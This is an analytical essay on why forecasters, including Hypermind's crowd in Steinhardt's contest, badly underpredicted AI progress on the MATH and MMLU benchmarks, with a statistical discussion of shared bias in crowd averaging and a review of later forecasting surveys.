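Until 14 August 2022, six weeks after Minerva appeared, the forecasters could revise their predictions for June 2023. By July the crowd had raised its median forecast for MATH from 21% to 64.1%, and for MMLU from 63.4% to 72.5%.

The actual MATH score, 69.6%, fell within the range of the crowd's new forecast. That score came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. OpenAI also reported a score about ten points higher, using a separate model to pick the best of many solutions, but Steinhardt disqualified that result because the developers had trained on data that the rules excluded. His ruling made the crowd look more accurate.

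The top MMLU score, 86.4%, was again far outside the crowd's range. It is recorded in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, which copied the Hypermind question. GPT-4 achieved this score too, in this case without any special training for the test. The crowd had forecast about 72.5%. Its error of 13.9 points was larger than the first year's 10.4, even though the forecasters were looking less than a year ahead and had just seen how badly they had underestimated progress.

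Simple arithmetic should have told them that 72.5% was too low. Chinchilla held the overall record of 67.5%, but it averaged only 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. Minerva scored 75.0% on those. A system that matched Minerva on these subjects and Chinchilla on the rest would have scored:

67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%

Nobody had built such a system, but both sets of abilities existed by July 2022. Together they would have achieved a higher score than the crowd's median forecast for a year later. Steinhardt published this calculation about a month before the forecasts closed and called the median too low.

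### The results for 2024 and 2025

Steinhardt published evaluations of the first two rounds but apparently not of the last two, and his 2023 evaluation covered only MATH and MMLU. The contest is therefore known mainly for the two benchmarks where the forecasters did worst. They may have done reasonably well on the vision tests in later years too.

The answer to the MATH question for June 2024 is probably 91.1%. In March 2025, Metaculus showed that figure, undated, as the latest result for its copy of the question. It matches a score that Google reported in May 2024 for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised in mathematics.

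The final outcome is known less exactly. Metaculus closed *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) to new forecasts on 29 June 2025 but had not settled the last answer by that October. In a separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked for the best result before 2025, which was 94.8%. The best score can't go down over time, so the June 2025 figure must be at least that high.

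| Date | Forecast for MATH made in 2021 | Best score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 48.6 |
| June 2024 | 31% | 91.1% (probable) | 60.1 |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% | at least 42.8 |

The gap was smaller in 2025 because the scores had almost reached 100% and could not rise much further, while the forecasts were still climbing. It doesn't mean that the crowd was better at predicting the distant future.

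On MMLU, Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, and OpenAI reported about 92% for o1 in September 2024. Both scores reached the 90% that Steinhardt had used to approximate expert performance. Forecasters in a different tournament in 2022 also underestimated progress on both benchmarks, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, an account by the Forecasting Research Institute.

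Neither benchmark is now much use for comparing the best AI systems, because they have so few points left to gain. Developers have moved on to harder tests, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems are well beyond most of those in MATH. AI systems reached gold-medal level there in 2025 but failed to solve the sixth problem, usually the hardest. In July 2026 several systems got a perfect score of 42, according to *hurtling through 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

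## Why the forecasters underpredicted

The contest's two worst mistakes probably had different causes. In 2021 almost everyone whose view of MATH is on record expected far too little progress, including people who didn't have to contend with the small prizes and awkward software of Hypermind's contest. In 2022 Hypermind's crowd was too low again on MMLU, but by then other forecasters were about right. The prizes and software therefore explain the second mistake better than the first.

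### Money, software and old forecasts

The prizes averaged about $20 per participant for each benchmark and date, and Steinhardt wondered whether that was enough to make people try hard. A careful forecast of MATH would have taken hours of reading about language models, and few people do that for $20. But Servan-Schreiber says in his November 2025 talk that the superforecasters in the IARPA study earned about $200 a year for answering hundreds of questions, and that their forecasts were still 30% better than those of professional CIA analysts.

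Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. The group gave only about a one in four chance to a score above 50.3%, which Minerva reached in June 2022. The group was well paid and used different software that let members enter any distribution, so neither low pay nor Hypermind's software can be the main reason for the first miss on MATH.

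The software did make the crowd look more certain than it was, because it limited how wide a distribution people could enter. The limit varied from question to question. Eli Lifland, a member of Samotsvety who also entered the contest, complained in 2021, before anyone knew the results, that he wanted all his forecasts to be substantially wider. After the first round, he estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the actual score without the limit. The crowd's interval might have included it too. On MATH, he hadn't used the full width available, and he thought it about 90% likely that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile if he had been free to draw any shape.

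The shape of the forecast distributions mattered as well as their width. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 thought there was a 15% chance of a breakthrough that would take MATH scores to around 50%, and otherwise expected about 10%. Her distribution would have two humps, which Metaculus allowed and Hypermind didn't. Her 90% interval would have included Minerva's score. But her median would still have been about 10%, and the crowd's forecasts had medians that were too low as well as intervals that were too narrow.

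Another participant suspected that many forecasts were old, and that Hypermind had lowered uninformed people's guesses by displaying the current record next to the question. Old forecasts can't explain much of the first miss, since Steinhardt was scoring predictions made that summer. They probably don't explain much of the second either, because the crowd tripled its median for MATH within weeks of Minerva's release. That could hardly have happened if most of its members had stopped paying attention or if the algorithm had given old forecasts much weight.

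Anchoring on the displayed score is more plausible. The crowd's first forecasts for MATH and MMLU were only 6 or 7 points above the records at the time, and its 2022 forecast for MMLU was 5 points above. But a forecaster who sincerely expected slow progress would have given the same numbers, and nobody ran the contest without displaying the score. Knowing the record didn't force anyone to guess low, since Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd also knew it when they forecast MMLU in July 2022, and the result fell well within both their ranges.

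### The forecasters

Steinhardt later remarked that the forecasters Hypermind had recruited didn't seem very good at AI questions, or else hadn't been trying hard enough. Yet better-qualified people did no better in 2021. Steinhardt himself had expected slower progress on MATH than the crowd did. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have been further off than he was, although hardly any had recorded forecasts that could confirm this. An excellent general forecasting record was evidently little help to Lifland, who also predicted lower scores than the crowd on both MATH and MMLU. He was ninth on Metaculus's overall leaderboard at the time and first on that of another forecasting site, INFER, but he reports in *Personal forecasting retrospective* (Lifland, 2022) that he finished 70th of 146 in the contest's first round. (Steinhardt counted only 60 to 70 participants, so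 the ranking probably includes people who joined later or answered only some of the questions.)

All these people had read much the same things. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, they reported that "accuracy is increasing very slowly with model size" and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if the trend continued. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper quoted the passage in their newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in 2023. The warning was reasonable, but it rested on tests of very few systems, and researchers had barely begun to look for better methods. Lifland thinks his main mistake was underestimating how many easy improvements researchers would find after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, drew so many of them to the field. Minerva's extra training and its voting among answers were two such improvements.

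He also thinks he gave too little weight to how fast scores had risen on earlier language benchmarks. AI systems passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, about a year and a half after its release. The AI researcher Owain Evans pointed to LAMBADA, which tests whether a system can predict the last word of a passage. The best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly as later happened on MATH. This is the most useful criticism of the 2021 forecasts, because anyone could have looked those cases up at the time. But Evans admitted that it is easier to make in hindsight, and people may better remember the benchmarks where scores rose quickly. In the same contest, progress on Adversarial CIFAR-10 was slower than forecast.

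By the summer of 2022, only some forecasters had adjusted. In July 2022, Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023. His MATH forecast was slightly too high, with the result at his 41st percentile, and his MMLU forecast was slightly too low, with the result at his 66th. He had listed ways systems might improve, such as larger models and better prompting, and estimated how many points each might add. On MATH, he had expected only some of these improvements to arrive, but most of them did.

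The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute that year, allows a comparison between superforecasters and specialists. It brought together 169 people, who made forecasts and then tried to persuade each other. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to the AI results that later occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
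|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts also underpredicted AI progress, but by less than the superforecasters. This may be because they knew the subject better, or because experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field. The tournament's climate questions suggest the second explanation, since experts there also expected more from technology than superforecasters did, and were less accurate for it. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. They were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were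 about equally accurate.

Expertise didn't guarantee good forecasts about AI. Cotra and Piper describe a mid-2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. The researchers thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT was doing it within months.

In 2023 Steinhardt ranked the forecasters on MATH and MMLU. He put Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind's crowd. The ranking rests on two questions, and he was judging himself. The tournament had asked about 2024, so he had to compare its forecasts with Metaculus's latest expectations instead of real scores. Later results support his placing the experts above the superforecasters. Hypermind came last mostly because of MMLU. On MATH he thought its crowd had done better than he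 had, because its range was narrower and still contained the answer. But the crowd's miss on MMLU is hard to excuse, because its members had up to a month longer than he did and he had publicly warned about their median.

### Why averaging did not help

Servan-Schreiber's case for crowds depends on individual errors canceling out. In the 2025 talk, he says when he overestimates something, there is a good chance that somebody else will underestimate it by the same amount. The errors didn't cancel out in the 2021 MATH forecasts, because nearly everyone guessed too low.

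Suppose three people had forecast scores of 8%, 12% and 18% for June 2022, when the actual score was 50.3%. Their squared errors are about 1,789, 1,467 and 1,043, which average 1,433. The mean forecast is 12.7%, and the variance of the three forecasts around it is about 17. The diversity prediction theorem gives the crowd's squared error as 1,433 − 17 = 1,416, and squaring the gap between the mean forecast and the actual score gives the same figure. The theorem holds, but the crowd is still off by almost 38 points, while its most optimistic member is off by about 32.

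Greater disagreement wouldn't necessarily have helped. If the three forecasts had been 2%, 12% and 24%, the variance would have risen by 64, from 17 to 81. But the average individual error would also have risen by 64, to 1,497, so the crowd's error would still have been 1,416.

A simple model shows why. Write each forecast as

xᵢ = t + b + eᵢ

where t is the true value, b is an error that everyone shares, and eᵢ is a person's own error. If the personal errors are independent, average zero and have variance v, then the expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is

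b² + v/n

Adding people shrinks only the second term, v/n. In his talk, Servan-Schreiber uses the statistician Francis Galton's data on 787 people guessing the weight of an ox at a country fair. The average of ten guesses has about a third of the typical individual's error, and it takes 100 guesses to divide the error by three again. This fits the model with b close to zero, where the error falls with the square root of n. The fairgoers had no common reason to guess too high or too low, but the MATH forecasters did, and their b was about −38. If their personal errors had a standard deviation of 5 points, v/n for 65 people would be 0.4, compared with a b² of more than 1,400, so recruiting another thousand similar people would have made no visible difference.

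Evidence from the Metaculus AI tournament fits this. In his analysis for Open Philanthropy, Prieto found that accuracy was unrelated to the number of people who had answered a question, which ranged from 25 to 100. The evidence for averaging is stronger in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical participant's but didn't clearly beat an algorithm that extended the current trend.

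The model also shows a problem with Servan-Schreiber's 2021 claim to ActuIA that the more experts diverge because a subject is complex, the more likely their combined opinion is to be the most reliable. He is right if "most reliable" means better than the typical expert's opinion, because the variance is exactly the crowd's advantage over its average member. But the crowd can still be far from the truth. More disagreement reduces its error only if the individual errors stay the same size, and experts who disagree because a subject is difficult will usually be making larger errors too. In the 2025 talk he drops the comparison with individuals and claims, wrongly as a general rule, that the less people agree, the more likely the group is to be right.

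He could answer that his recipe also requires independent minds, and that the forecasters weren't independent if they had all absorbed the same pessimism. That would be a fair defence, but it would make the recipe difficult to use, because people who form their opinions separately can still share an error from reading the same papers, and there may be no sign of it before the answer is known. He does not appear to have made this argument, or any other public reply to the contest's result, in English or French. He doesn't mention the contest in the 2025 talk or in his 2026 accuracy report.

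### Whether his track record carries over

Hypermind's good record is weak evidence of how well it forecasts AI benchmarks, because few of its markets concern science or technology and Servan-Schreiber gives no separate accuracy score for those that do. His analysis also covers only markets in which one answer wins outright. Steinhardt's participants had to draw a distribution over a range of scores, which is a different skill. Lifland, for instance, was well calibrated on Metaculus's yes/no questions, but his distributions for quantities were too narrow.

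Elections also differ from benchmarks in ways that help a crowd forecast them. The candidates are known, there are polls, and forecasters have seen hundreds of earlier elections, whereas MATH had one published set of results and no history. If forecasters share an error about one election, it may be in the opposite direction at the next, so such errors tend to cancel out in an average over a thousand markets. But an error about how fast language models are improving affects every question on the subject.

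The first MATH forecast was made less than eleven months ahead, well within the 24 months for which Hypermind recommends prediction markets, so the time horizon doesn't explain its error. The larger errors for 2023 and 2024 came from the same mistaken expectation. Hypermind also recommends crowds when there is little data or the past is no longer a good guide, as with a new benchmark in a fast-moving field.

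Servan-Schreiber told ActuIA that success in forecasting can only mean being less wrong than other methods. On MATH, the crowd was less wrong than Steinhardt, Lifland or a forecaster who assumed that the record would stay at 6.9%. A forecast based on the history of similar benchmarks might have been more accurate than the crowd's, but nobody seems to have registered one.

### Forecasts since the contest

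Later crowds have forecast AI benchmarks fairly well a year ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025. The publication AI Digest recruited them, mostly through social media and its newsletter.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
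| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters expected large jumps in benchmark scores, and most of those jumps happened. Their forecast for FrontierMath was within a point, and their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Their only large error was on Cybench, where they guessed too low, partly because some assumed AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

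This crowd had two advantages over Hypermind's. Its members followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Many had also just seen OpenAI's o3 model raise the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, while nobody had seen a comparable jump on MATH by the summer of 2021. Optimism alone doesn't seem to explain why this crowd did better, since the members who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

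The forecasters did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The evidence of anchoring is better here than in Steinhardt's contest, because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was months out of date, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents started too low and also expected too little growth. They thought revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

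Cotra, who came third in that survey, was too cautious the following year. In January 2026 she chose ten tasks and gave AI an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. She reviewed them in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026) and judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. AI was furthest ahead of her forecast in mathematics, where it had solved the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad, one of her easier tasks. The harder mathematics task was to write a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and she thought AI had met it "in spirit". Progress in video and practical organisation was roughly on schedule, and no AI had come close to planning a wedding on its own. Her scoring involves a good deal of judgement, and she warns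 that easily specified tasks, like the ones she chose, also tend to be easier for AI.

Forecasters also still disagree about benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that its newer panel's median forecasts are low, but that a quarter of the superforecasters expect AI to solve at least 60% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by 2030.
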